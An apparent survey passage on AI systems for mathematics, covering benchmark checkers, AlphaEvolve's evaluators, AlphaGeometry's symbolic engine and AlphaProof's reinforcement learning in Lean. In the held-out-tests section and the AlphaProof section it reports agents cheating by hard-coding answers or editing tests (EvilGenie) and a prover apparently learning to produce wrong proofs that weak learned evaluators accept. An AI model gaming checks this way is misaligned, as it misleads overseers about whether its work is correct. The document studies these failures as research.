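One of HorizonMath's accepted answers went well beyond the required match. GPT-5.4 Pro found a formula for an integral that arises in physics,

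$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.77425,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and a short derivation from known identities shows why they are equal. Specialists verified this result and the benchmark's five other new ones.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, from the research group Epoch AI, contains 50 unsolved problems, each with its own checking program. Some of these programs look for strong numerical evidence rather than a full proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their checkers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". The wording suggests the main worry was that the checkers would miss correct solutions, which would make a model's score too low.

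When a checker approves a solution, Epoch AI records the approval on the problem's page but adds the problem to the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). For example, a problem about the symmetries of the 2-adic numbers, an alternative number system used in number theory, counted as solved only after David Roe and David Turturean had turned the models' output into a full proof (highlearningrate, *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline*, 2026).

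Epoch AI also estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems (5 to 20) have no solution of the kind requested. HorizonMath also includes a task that may be impossible. It asks for three 10×10 Latin squares, which are grids where each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. When any two of the three are laid over each other, every ordered pair of symbols must appear exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, so the solver, or the person paying for the search, has to judge when to give up.

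### Exact arithmetic

Computers usually round numbers to about 16 digits. Working with whole numbers or fractions avoids the rounding but is slower. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast evaluator that rounded and sometimes accepted bad candidates, and a slower one that used fractions.

A search can also use approximate numbers and leave the exact check until the end. The *kissing number* is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. During the search, the evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, but rounding could keep the total from ever reaching exactly zero.

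The final answer avoids the problem by giving 593 points with whole-number coordinates. If every two points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the centre, the directions to any two of them differ by at least 60 degrees, because the longest side of a triangle lies opposite its largest angle. Spheres placed in those directions therefore do not overlap. Since the coordinates are whole numbers, the squared distances are too, so a program can check all 175,528 pairs without rounding.

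Exactness can limit what a search finds. In a problem about how often a set of lines can pass through a set of points, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements cannot be drawn that way, so the search could not find them.

A cautious evaluator sometimes gives a weaker result that can be trusted. AlphaEvolve searched for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the team divided the solid into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, while the team estimates the actual volume at 1.84. The best earlier candidate had an estimated volume of 1.77.

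### Held-out tests

Another safeguard is to run the winning program on cases not used in the search. For example, a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The evaluator tested programs only where *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but when the team ran one of its programs on other sizes, the results were inconsistent.

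Held-out cases don't help if programs can interfere with the test itself, because they can do the same with the new cases. Held-out cases may also add little to other safeguards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat by hard-coding answers or editing the tests. A language model acting as judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

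Some false patterns pass every test a computer can run. In a problem about sums and products of numbers modulo a prime, AlphaEvolve's construction appeared to beat a known growth rate for primes around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that its advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would become negligible as the sets grew. The relevant quantity changes so slowly that even primes of this size are too small to show the long-run behaviour.

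### Formal proof of the final result

A formal proof of the final result makes the evaluator's faults irrelevant. The team obtained one for *Kakeya sets* in three dimensions. Take a grid of *p*<sup>3</sup> points, where *p* is a prime and coordinates wrap around modulo *p*. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve was scored on many large primes at once, which led to a general construction with at most

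$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The improvement on earlier work is only in the smaller terms of the formula.

The evaluator could test the construction on a finite list of primes but could not prove the formula for all of them. Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning model, wrote an informal proof, and AlphaProof turned it into Lean code. The result still depends on Lean's trusted base and leaves open whether a smaller Kakeya set exists.

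Formal proof is also not always available. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found another promising construction, but Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise. The team also had no exact formula for the size of the sets, so they could not compare the claimed result with computed values and instead checked the proof by hand.

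## AlphaGeometry: a language model suggests points and a symbolic engine proves

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a score that measures partial success, and an unfinished proof has no obvious score. AlphaGeometry, a system for proving theorems in plane geometry that Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, avoids this problem by having a language model write only one small part of the proof. A *symbolic engine*, an ordinary program with fixed rules, makes all the deductions, and the model adds points to the diagram when the engine gets stuck.

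### A proof with one added point

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, explain the system with a school theorem: if the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at B and C. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), whose *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* describes the system's successor, write the goal in AlphaGeometry's formal language as

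```
eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

This means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

The engine starts from AB = AC, applies its rules and runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal. The model then suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC, so the engine can also use the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD belongs to both), so they are congruent and angles ABD and ACD are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the base angles of the original triangle.

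Drawing an extra point changes nothing about the triangle, so a poor suggestion can't make the theorem false. It only wastes the engine's time.

The engine has two parts. One applies rules of the form "if X, then Y", such as the rule for congruent triangles. The other turns equal angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them. For example, from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d* it can deduce that *b* = *d*, because the first equation gives *a* + *c* = 2*b* and the second gives *a* + *c* = 2*d*. When the engine reasons about ratios, the letters stand for logarithms of lengths, so this would show that two segments are equally long. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. If they stop without a proof, the engine is definitely stuck, so the language model isn't needed to detect this.

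There is no limit to the points one could add, so AlphaGeometry explores many suggestions in parallel. It keeps the 512 sequences of added points to which the language model assigns the highest probability, and extends them for up to 16 rounds. This probability is a weak form of self-assessment, because it reflects how typical a construction looks given the model's training. It affects which points the engine tries first but not whether a proof is accepted.

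### Training on the engine's own theorems

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh and colleagues used the symbolic engine to generate proofs. They created nearly a billion random diagrams and ran the engine forward on each to deduce whatever it could. For each fact it deduced, they traced the deductions back to the smallest set of assumptions they could find that led to it. They then used the assumptions and the fact as a problem, with the deductions as its solution.

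Tracing back also produced examples of added points. In one diagram, the engine proved that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, and the proof used two points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw either line. The researchers moved D and E from the problem statement to the start of the solution. A model trained on such examples has to supply the missing points itself.

A 72-hour run on 100,000 processors produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed added points. The set contained none of the olympiad problems in the main test. The language model, with only 151 million parameters, trained on the full set and then again on the 9 million. If the engine is sound, the training data contained no wrong proofs.

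Leaving out the first round of training cut the number of test problems solved from 25 to 21, even though 91% of the proofs in that round contain no added points. This is probably because a model can choose better points once it has learned what the engine can deduce without them.

### What the engine does alone

The main test consisted of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000. Trinh and colleagues also ran parts of the system separately:

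| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of these problems, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem. GPT-4, writing whole proofs in English, solved none, so the engine was essential. But more than half of AlphaGeometry's successes did not need the language model, and adding algebra to the rules was enough to solve seven more problems.

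Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt the engine as *Newclid*, argue that the small test exaggerates the model's importance. On a larger set of 231 problems, the engine with human-designed heuristics solves 92.2% and AlphaGeometry 98.7%, a gain of only 6.5 percentage points. But the engine with heuristics left only 18 problems unsolved, and AlphaGeometry reduced that to three, so the model did make a large difference to the hard cases.

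### Problems the engine cannot express

AlphaGeometry can only attempt problems that can be stated in its formal language. The original language had nine basic relations, such as "these three points lie on a line" and "these two segments are equal". Chervonyi and colleagues found that it covered 66% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The 30 test problems came from that 66%. The researchers split the geometry problems from the whole period into 50 formal problems, of which AlphaGeometry solved 27, or 54%.

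AlphaGeometry2 raised coverage to 88% and the share solved to 84%, or 42 of the 50. The new language can express linear equations between lengths, what happens to one point as another moves, and problems that require finding the size of an angle. It can also define a point by three conditions at once, while the old language allowed at most two. Of the eight problems AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve, six involved inequalities or an unspecified number of points. The new language can't express these, so a better language model would not help with them.

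A translation can also leave out part of a problem. The first problem of the 2004 olympiad asks for a proof that a point P lies on the side BC of a triangle, so P must be between B and C. AlphaGeometry's version required only a proof that P, B and C lie on one line. Its proof showed that one of the original assumptions was unnecessary for this weaker conclusion, and Trinh and colleagues present this as the discovery of a more general theorem. They also note that the proof does not guarantee that P is between B and C, which a contestant would have had to show.

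For the original system, people translated the problems into its formal language. For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini model, which correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express. The automated version solved the 2025 olympiad's geometry problem in 20 seconds, starting from its ordinary wording. A year earlier, AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof together had finished one point below the gold-medal cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

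### A faster engine and a wider search

The new engine can also prove that two points with different names are the same point. Suppose lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a circle. This may be hard to prove directly, but the model can suggest a point X′ where *a* meets the circle, and the engine can try to prove that X′ is on *b*. If it succeeds, X′ must be X, because two different lines meet only once, so X is on the circle. The old engine required all points to be distinct and could not reason this way.

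The engine is also much faster. On 25 problems it can't solve alone, the average time to finish its deductions fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds, which leaves time to try far more points.

AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches at once, with different models and settings. Some are narrow and deep, others wide and shallow. When one of them proves a fact about the original diagram, it puts the fact in a shared database, even if its own attempt at the problem fails. The other searches can use the fact without checking whether its source is reliable, because the engine has already proved it. A single search of the old kind solved 38 of the 50 problems, and the combined searches solved 42.

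The model now receives three lists from the engine before it suggests a point: what the engine has proved, what it could prove by assuming the goal, and what only appears true in the drawing. A fact on the second list but not the first might be a useful intermediate step. The old model received only the problem and the points added so far. InternGeometry, the language-model agent in *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, also uses feedback from an engine. It proposes intermediate claims as well as points, and revises its approach after the engine tests them.

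AlphaGeometry2's models are still poor at suggesting the right point on the first try. On 26 problems that need added points, using only the most likely suggestion solved two, and drawing 32 varied suggestions without a tree search solved nine. The full system solves 42 problems, 16 of which the engine can solve alone, so the wider search makes up for many poor suggestions.

### Rivals that need no language model

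Algebra offers a different way to prove the isosceles theorem. Put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). Since AB = AC,

$$x^2+y^2=(x-2)^2+y^2,$$

which gives *x* = 1. The tangents of the base angles are *y*/*x* and *y*/(2 − *x*), and both are now equal to *y*. The proof needs no added point. *Wu's method*, which dates from the 1970s, mechanises calculations of this sort by turning a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In theory it can decide any theorem that consists of equations, but in practice the polynomials can become too large for the computer's memory.

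Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, all but one within five seconds on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21, with no neural network and a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had failed on, which brought their combined total to 27.

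Wu's method adds no points, so it can't show whether choosing them well requires a trained model. Duan, Liang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). They kept the loop but added points at random, and solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28 by preferring points that show some coincidence in the drawing. For instance, it may add the reflection of one point through another if that reflection happens to fall on an existing circle.

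*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) presents TongGeometry, which returns to neural networks. It also invents problems, one of which appeared in a Beijing qualifying competition for China's national team. The table compares these systems on the same 30 problems, using figures from Trinh, Chervonyi, Duan and their colleagues:

| System | What chooses the added points | Engine alone | With added points |
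|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Small language model | 14 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 15 | 30 |
| TongGeometry | Neural networks | 18 | 30 |
| HAGeo's random baseline | Chance | 15 | 25 |
| HAGeo | Heuristics | 15 | 28 |

Adding points helps a lot in every system, but most of the gain doesn't require a neural network. AlphaGeometry's model may still have been useful, because the random baseline ran on HAGeo's engine, which is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle identical points. On AlphaGeometry's engine, the human-designed heuristics that Trinh and colleagues tested solved only 18 problems.

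Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 olympiad-level problems, most of them from other competitions, and ran the systems on one 64-core machine, with a GPU for AlphaGeometry's model. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of the problems, adding random points solved 50%, and HAGeo solved 64%. AlphaGeometry had to run a much smaller search than in its original test, which used 10,000 processors. Duan and colleagues did not include AlphaGeometry2, which solved 20 of 30 particularly hard problems from the olympiad's shortlists in a separate test. A trained proposer may still be useful on problems like those.

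A very large training set seems less important. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a system that solved 22 of the 30 olympiad problems using a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model trained on only 100,000 synthetic problems. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when trained on a fifth of its data, about 20 million examples.

TongGeometry gives some evidence that self-assessment helps the search a little. The system solved 30 problems with its *value function*, a learned estimate of how promising an unfinished attempt is, and 28 without it.

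### The engine as its own checker

Unlike Lean, AlphaGeometry has no separate kernel. The engine that finds a deduction also certifies it, so the trusted base includes every rule, the algebra code and the program that writes out the proof.

Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, for the first problem of the 2020 olympiad. The proof derives that one angle equals the angle between the lines NO and NM, and that a second angle equals the angle between NO and NE. Step 9 uses these results to equate the first angle with the second. That follows only if M, N and E are collinear, so that NM and NE are the same line, but the proof never shows this. Duan and colleagues suspect an error in the code and count AlphaGeometry's score as 24.

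According to Trinh and colleagues, the system checks each step numerically as well as logically. Measuring the drawing can reveal a false statement, but not a missing reason for a true one. Olympiad problems require proofs of true statements, so such gaps are easy to miss.

The engine also relies on the diagram for some facts, such as whether two points are distinct. Sicca and colleagues found that it used hard-coded rules missing from its published list, and that random choices in drawing the diagram could change the proof. AlphaGeometry2 includes its diagram checks in each proof, so readers can at least see them.

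A coach of the US olympiad team did some of the missing independent checking: he read AlphaGeometry's solutions for 2000 and 2015 and recommended full marks. Chervonyi and colleagues later built a tool that reruns the engine on one step at a time, giving it only the facts and the rule that the step cites. They used it to test proofs written entirely by language models. The tool should catch an omission like the one in step 9, but it would miss a faulty rule because it uses the same engine. A faulty rule could also have put wrong proofs into the training data, and the model might then have learned to add points that trigger that rule.

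If geometry proofs were written in Lean, its kernel would check them. *Euclean* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that specialised geometry languages add to what must be trusted and get less scrutiny than mature proof assistants. But Lean's library requires explicit assumptions that a diagram makes obvious, for example that the three corners of a triangle aren't on one line. Euclean uses a language model to add them. Human experts judged 49% of its first-choice translations correct, and a prover trained on the translated problems proved only 15.1% of them. Some of the failures may be due to the translations, since a problem with a missing assumption can be false. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a system that looks for such errors while it tries to prove a theorem, and uses Lean to verify any counterexample it finds.

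## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning inside Lean

AlphaGeometry's engine certified its own deductions and could only handle plane geometry. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, works inside Lean. It can attempt any problem that can be stated in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks its proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof as a system that learns to find proofs by *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes attempts, earns a reward for those that work, and adjusts itself to earn more. It is modeled on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

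An unfinished proof has no obvious score, so AlphaProof uses a neural network to estimate how much of the proof is left. Its search relies on this estimate, which is a form of self-assessment.

### A proof as a series of moves

AlphaProof treats a proof as a single-player game. The position is the list of open goals with their assumptions, and a move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the new goals or an error, and the game ends when no goals are left. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of proving that every whole number is even or odd, where the tactic `intro n` fixes an arbitrary number *n* and leaves the goal "*n* is even or *n* is odd".

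Every tactic costs one point. If a tactic splits a goal into several, only the most expensive of the resulting branches counts. For a tactic that leaves the goals *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>k</sub>, the score from the original goal *s* is therefore

$$G(s) = -1 + \min\big(G(s_1), \dots, G(s_k)\big),$$

and a tactic that leaves no goals scores −1. The short Lean theorem that turned "p and q" into "q and p" used three tactics: `constructor`, and then one `exact` for each half. Its score is −1 + min(−1, −1) = −2, because the two halves are separate branches. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, explain that this scoring favours short proofs that split into independent parts.

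### The network and the search

A single network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics for a given position, six at a time, and estimates the score still to come, called the *value*. A value of −3 predicts that the longest remaining branch will take three more tactics. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on 300 billion tokens of text and code, and then on 300,000 examples of single proof steps from Mathlib, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues.

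The search builds a tree of positions. Each round starts from the original theorem and follows promising tactics down to a position it has not yet expanded. The network generates tactics there, Lean runs them, and the search discards any that cause errors. The search then uses the network's value for the position to update the average for every tactic along the path.

To decide which tactics are promising, AlphaZero-style searches use a rule that balances past results against curiosity. At position *s*, they pick the tactic *a* with the highest

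$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

*Q* is the average result of trying the tactic so far, and π is the probability that the network assigns to it. *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the position, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried this tactic there, and *c* sets the amount of exploration. The second term shrinks each time the search repeats a tactic, so the search eventually tries the ones it has neglected. Chen and Jiang describe AlphaProof's rule as similar to this one.

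Proofs differ from board games in two ways. A tactic may leave several goals, and the proof needs all of them. AlphaProof works first on the goal with the worst value, since proving the easy goals is useless if the hard one can't be proved. There is also no opponent, so the search never has to commit to a tactic. It can return to a position it visited long ago and sample more tactics from the network, so it can still find a proof when the right tactic wasn't among the first six.

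### What a wrong estimate can do

Suppose the theorem is that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, and the network suggests two ways to begin. The values are invented for illustration.

```
n² + n is even
│
├─ A: "it is enough to show that n is even"     value −2
│     ├─ if n is even, then n² + n is even      true
│     └─ n is even                              false for n = 1
│
└─ B: induction on n                            value −9
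      ├─ 0² + 0 is even                         true
      └─ if n² + n is even,
         then (n+1)² + (n+1) is even            true
```

Tactic A is valid because *n*² + *n* is even whenever *n* is, but it leaves a goal that is false for odd numbers. Tactic B leads to a short proof, since (*n* + 1)² + (*n* + 1) exceeds *n*² + *n* by the even number 2(*n* + 1). The network mistakenly rates A above B, so most early rounds of the search explore the branch under A.

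The search cannot finish the proof there, because that would take a Lean proof that every whole number is even. A sound kernel rejects every attempt at one, even if the network assigns the goal a value of −1. After enough failed rounds, the exploration term sends the search to B, where it finds the proof. If the computing budget runs out first, AlphaProof fails to prove a true theorem. A bad value can therefore slow the search or prevent it from finding a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

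This argument depends on Lean making the final check, but the software that runs tactics during a search is not quite the same as Lean's kernel. Kripner and Straka found that Lean REPL, the interface they used to run Lean from another program, had accepted some invalid proofs, so they now export every finished proof as ordinary Lean code and check it again. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark that includes a test of AlphaProof, counts a solution only if the kernel accepts the full proof term and the proof uses no forbidden axioms.

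### A narrow kind of self-assessment

The value approximates *E*[*G* | *s*], the average score from position *s* if AlphaProof continues as usual. It therefore depends on AlphaProof's abilities as well as on the mathematics. A goal with a two-line proof can have a very low value if the network hasn't learned the technique the proof needs, and the value can improve with more training even though the goal hasn't changed. A very low value may mean that the proof is long or that there isn't one, as Chen and Jiang point out, so it can't be used to judge whether the theorem is true.

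The value estimate may also be least reliable at dead ends, where the search most depends on it. Chen and Jiang describe the training data as positions and tactics from successful proofs and disproofs. Such data contains few dead ends, so the network may rate them too highly.

In July 2024, before Google DeepMind had released the details of AlphaProof, people on a Lean forum discussed what a prover should estimate about an unfinished proof, in a thread opened by a member of the AlphaProof team (Wieser, 2024, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*). An earlier prover, HyperTree Proof Search, had estimated the probability of success. One participant worried that this estimate becomes useless near the end of a proof, when success is likely after almost any tactic. An estimate of the remaining length still distinguishes a quick finish from a slow one.

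In AlphaProof, the network that suggests tactics also repeatedly scores unfinished proofs, and these scores determine where the search effort goes. The scores have no effect on whether a proof counts or earns a reward, but they affect training indirectly because they influence which proofs AlphaProof finds and then learns from. This could make its methods one-sided, but it can't put a false proof into the training data unless Lean accepts one.

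*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes an attempt to save time by replacing some of Lean's checks with neural networks while a prover trained. The best of these evaluators accepted 17.8% of wrong proofs early in training and 28.9% by the end. Two weaker ones ended up accepting 74.1% and 99.6%, which suggests that the prover had learned to produce wrong proofs that they would accept. In the best case, though, a prover trained with rewards from both Lean and the learned evaluator did almost as well as one trained with Lean alone, solving 62.2% of test problems on the first try compared with 62.4%.

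It is hard to say how much AlphaProof gains from its value estimate. The BFS-Prover paper, which describes a system that searches without one, argues that a simpler search can do better when a large pretrained language model suggests the tactics. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether this also holds for systems that split a proof into separate goals, as AlphaProof does.

### Eighty million practice problems

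A prover needs theorems to practise on, and people have written relatively few in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process called *autoformalization*. The model turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. These came without proofs, so AlphaProof had to find its own.

Many of the translations must have been wrong, but most of those were still good practice. For example, the original problem might be "show that *n*² ≥ 2*n* for every whole number *n* ≥ 2". If the translation has *n* ≥ 3 instead, the theorem is slightly different but still true, and Lean can check a proof of it just as well. If the translation drops the condition altogether, the statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with *n* = 1, where *n*² is 1 and 2*n* is 2. During the main training, AlphaProof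 aimed half of its attempts at disproof, so false statements were useful too. In either case, the reward is correct for the statement Lean received.

Some mistakes do make a problem worthless. If a translation contains assumptions that contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the proof may take a single step. AlphaProof deals with this through the program that selects its practice problems. Kripner and Straka explain how this selection works, and the supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the numbers:

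| Record on a problem | Weight in the selection |
|---|---|
| New, or solved only some of the time | 1 |
| Still undecided after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

A problem with a trivial proof soon drops to a thousandth of its original weight. The search limit for a problem starts at 250 rounds and rises by 17% each time AlphaProof fails to solve it, reaching the maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures.

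This record gives AlphaProof a second way to assess itself, cruder than the value. It contains only the results of Lean's checks on AlphaProof's past attempts at each problem, so it is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't help with problems AlphaProof has never attempted.

Mistranslating a problem into Lean is harmless only when the problem is used for training. When someone wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true, a correct proof of a different statement doesn't help them, and this has become a serious problem in research mathematics.

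### Practising for a single problem

If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train for that one problem. A language model writes variants of it, up to millions according to Hubert and colleagues. Some are easier, such as special cases, and others are more general or change an assumption. AlphaProof then repeats the same cycle as before, trying to prove the variants and the original and learning from each success. It first limits searches to 125 rounds and doubles the limit after each failure. A quarter of the training examples still come from Mathlib and the main training, presumably to keep the network from losing its earlier abilities.

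Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*. People do something similar when they are stuck and try a simpler case. The variants do not have to be true or even sensible, since proving them is only practice for proving the target statement, which does not change.

The table shows the share of past competition problems solved in two sets, one from the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The compute budgets are per problem. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, so 50 TPU-days could mean 50 chips running for a day.

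| Problems | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | With practice, 50 TPU-days | With practice, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
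| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Scores were higher with practice in every category except Putnam geometry, but practice also used at least 100 times as much computing, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain is due to practice itself. The best hint that practice itself helps is in linear algebra, where a 360-fold increase in plain search added 0.2 percentage points and the next 100-fold increase, with practice, added 11.1. In olympiad number theory, however, scores rose more from the increase in plain search than from the later increase with practice.

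The olympiad scores are for a slightly easier task than the one contestants face. Many olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google's published collection of olympiad problems in Lean, includes the answers in its problem statements. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* recommends leaving them out, so that an AI system has to find everything a contestant would.

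### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof did have to work without the answers at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it and AlphaGeometry2 solved four of the six problems:

| Problem | Subject | Solved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry2, in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither |
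| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof |

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the olympiad's rules and gave full marks to all four, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The total of 28 points out of 42 was worth a silver medal, one point short of gold. Only five of the 609 human contestants solved problem 6.

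AlphaProof and the contestants worked under different conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some problems, according to Scientific American. Gowers said that the contestants would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time, but that the result was well beyond what automatic provers could do before.

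**Finding the answers.** Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (*a*, *b*) for which the greatest common divisor of *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b* and *b*<sup>n</sup> + *a* is the same for all large enough *n*. The only such pair is (1, 1). In Lean, the problem becomes an equation between the set of pairs with this property and a second set, which the solver has to supply. Wieser told the forum that the team had taken precautions against AlphaProof filling this gap with something that changed the type of the equation. Lean would also accept a proof that the set equals itself, which doesn't answer the question, so a person still has to check that the supplied set is a real answer.

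The candidates came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could also run Python code. It produced hundreds of them, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. The guesses included the correct answer to all four problems that needed one, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in a second forum thread, Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. AlphaProof therefore had the correct answer to problem 5 but could not prove it, which resolves a question raised in Lemmata's blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* about whether that answer had been missing from the list.

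AlphaProof failed to solve problems 3 and 5. Problem 5 asks how many attempts a snail needs to be certain of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. A person can understand this in a minute, but stating it in Lean requires defining a strategy, for example as a function that takes everything the snail has learned so far and returns its next path. According to Lemmata, the team needed more than a day just to write the statement. On problem 3, they thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result worth one point, so they let it run for an extra day, but it made no progress.

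Two problems are not much evidence, but the benchmark scores show a similar pattern. AlphaProof solved only about a fifth of the olympiad combinatorics problems, even after 500 TPU-days of training on each problem.

AlphaProof's solution to problem 2 uses the same idea as one of the official solutions, looking at remainders after division by *ab* + 1, but its structure is very odd. Floris van Doorn, who read it on the forum, noticed that it begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, and does the entire proof in the base case, so the induction step is trivial. Such detours seem to be common in these searches. Kripner and Straka could remove unnecessary steps from 59% of their own system's proofs that were longer than one tactic.

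The blog post's author found the solution to problem 6 more disappointing. The problem is about functions that satisfy one of two equations for every pair of inputs, and a human solution builds up general facts about such functions. AlphaProof instead applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. The author called this a "low road" and suspected that it comes from rewarding only the outcome. I think most mathematicians would prefer the human proof, but the complaint is about what AlphaProof's proof explains and doesn't affect Lean's check that it is correct.

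An accepted proof is also only guaranteed to check in the versions of Lean and Mathlib that accepted it. In November 2025 a forum member copied one of AlphaProof's published Putnam proofs into a current version of Lean and got an error, because one of the tactics had changed. Wieser replied with directions to the original version.

### Which limits still hold

Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that people had translated the problems, that some solutions had taken days, and that the system had solved neither combinatorics problem. Chen and Jiang add that AlphaProof depends on what Mathlib already contains, and that its successes were mainly in competition mathematics.

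The need for translation was the first of these to disappear, at least for competitions. At the 2025 olympiad, experimental language models solved five of the six problems without needing them translated into Lean. This did not yet show that they were better than AlphaProof, because, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out, all five were significantly easier than the hardest problem AlphaProof had solved. Their proofs also lacked Lean's guarantee of correctness, so someone had to read and mark them.

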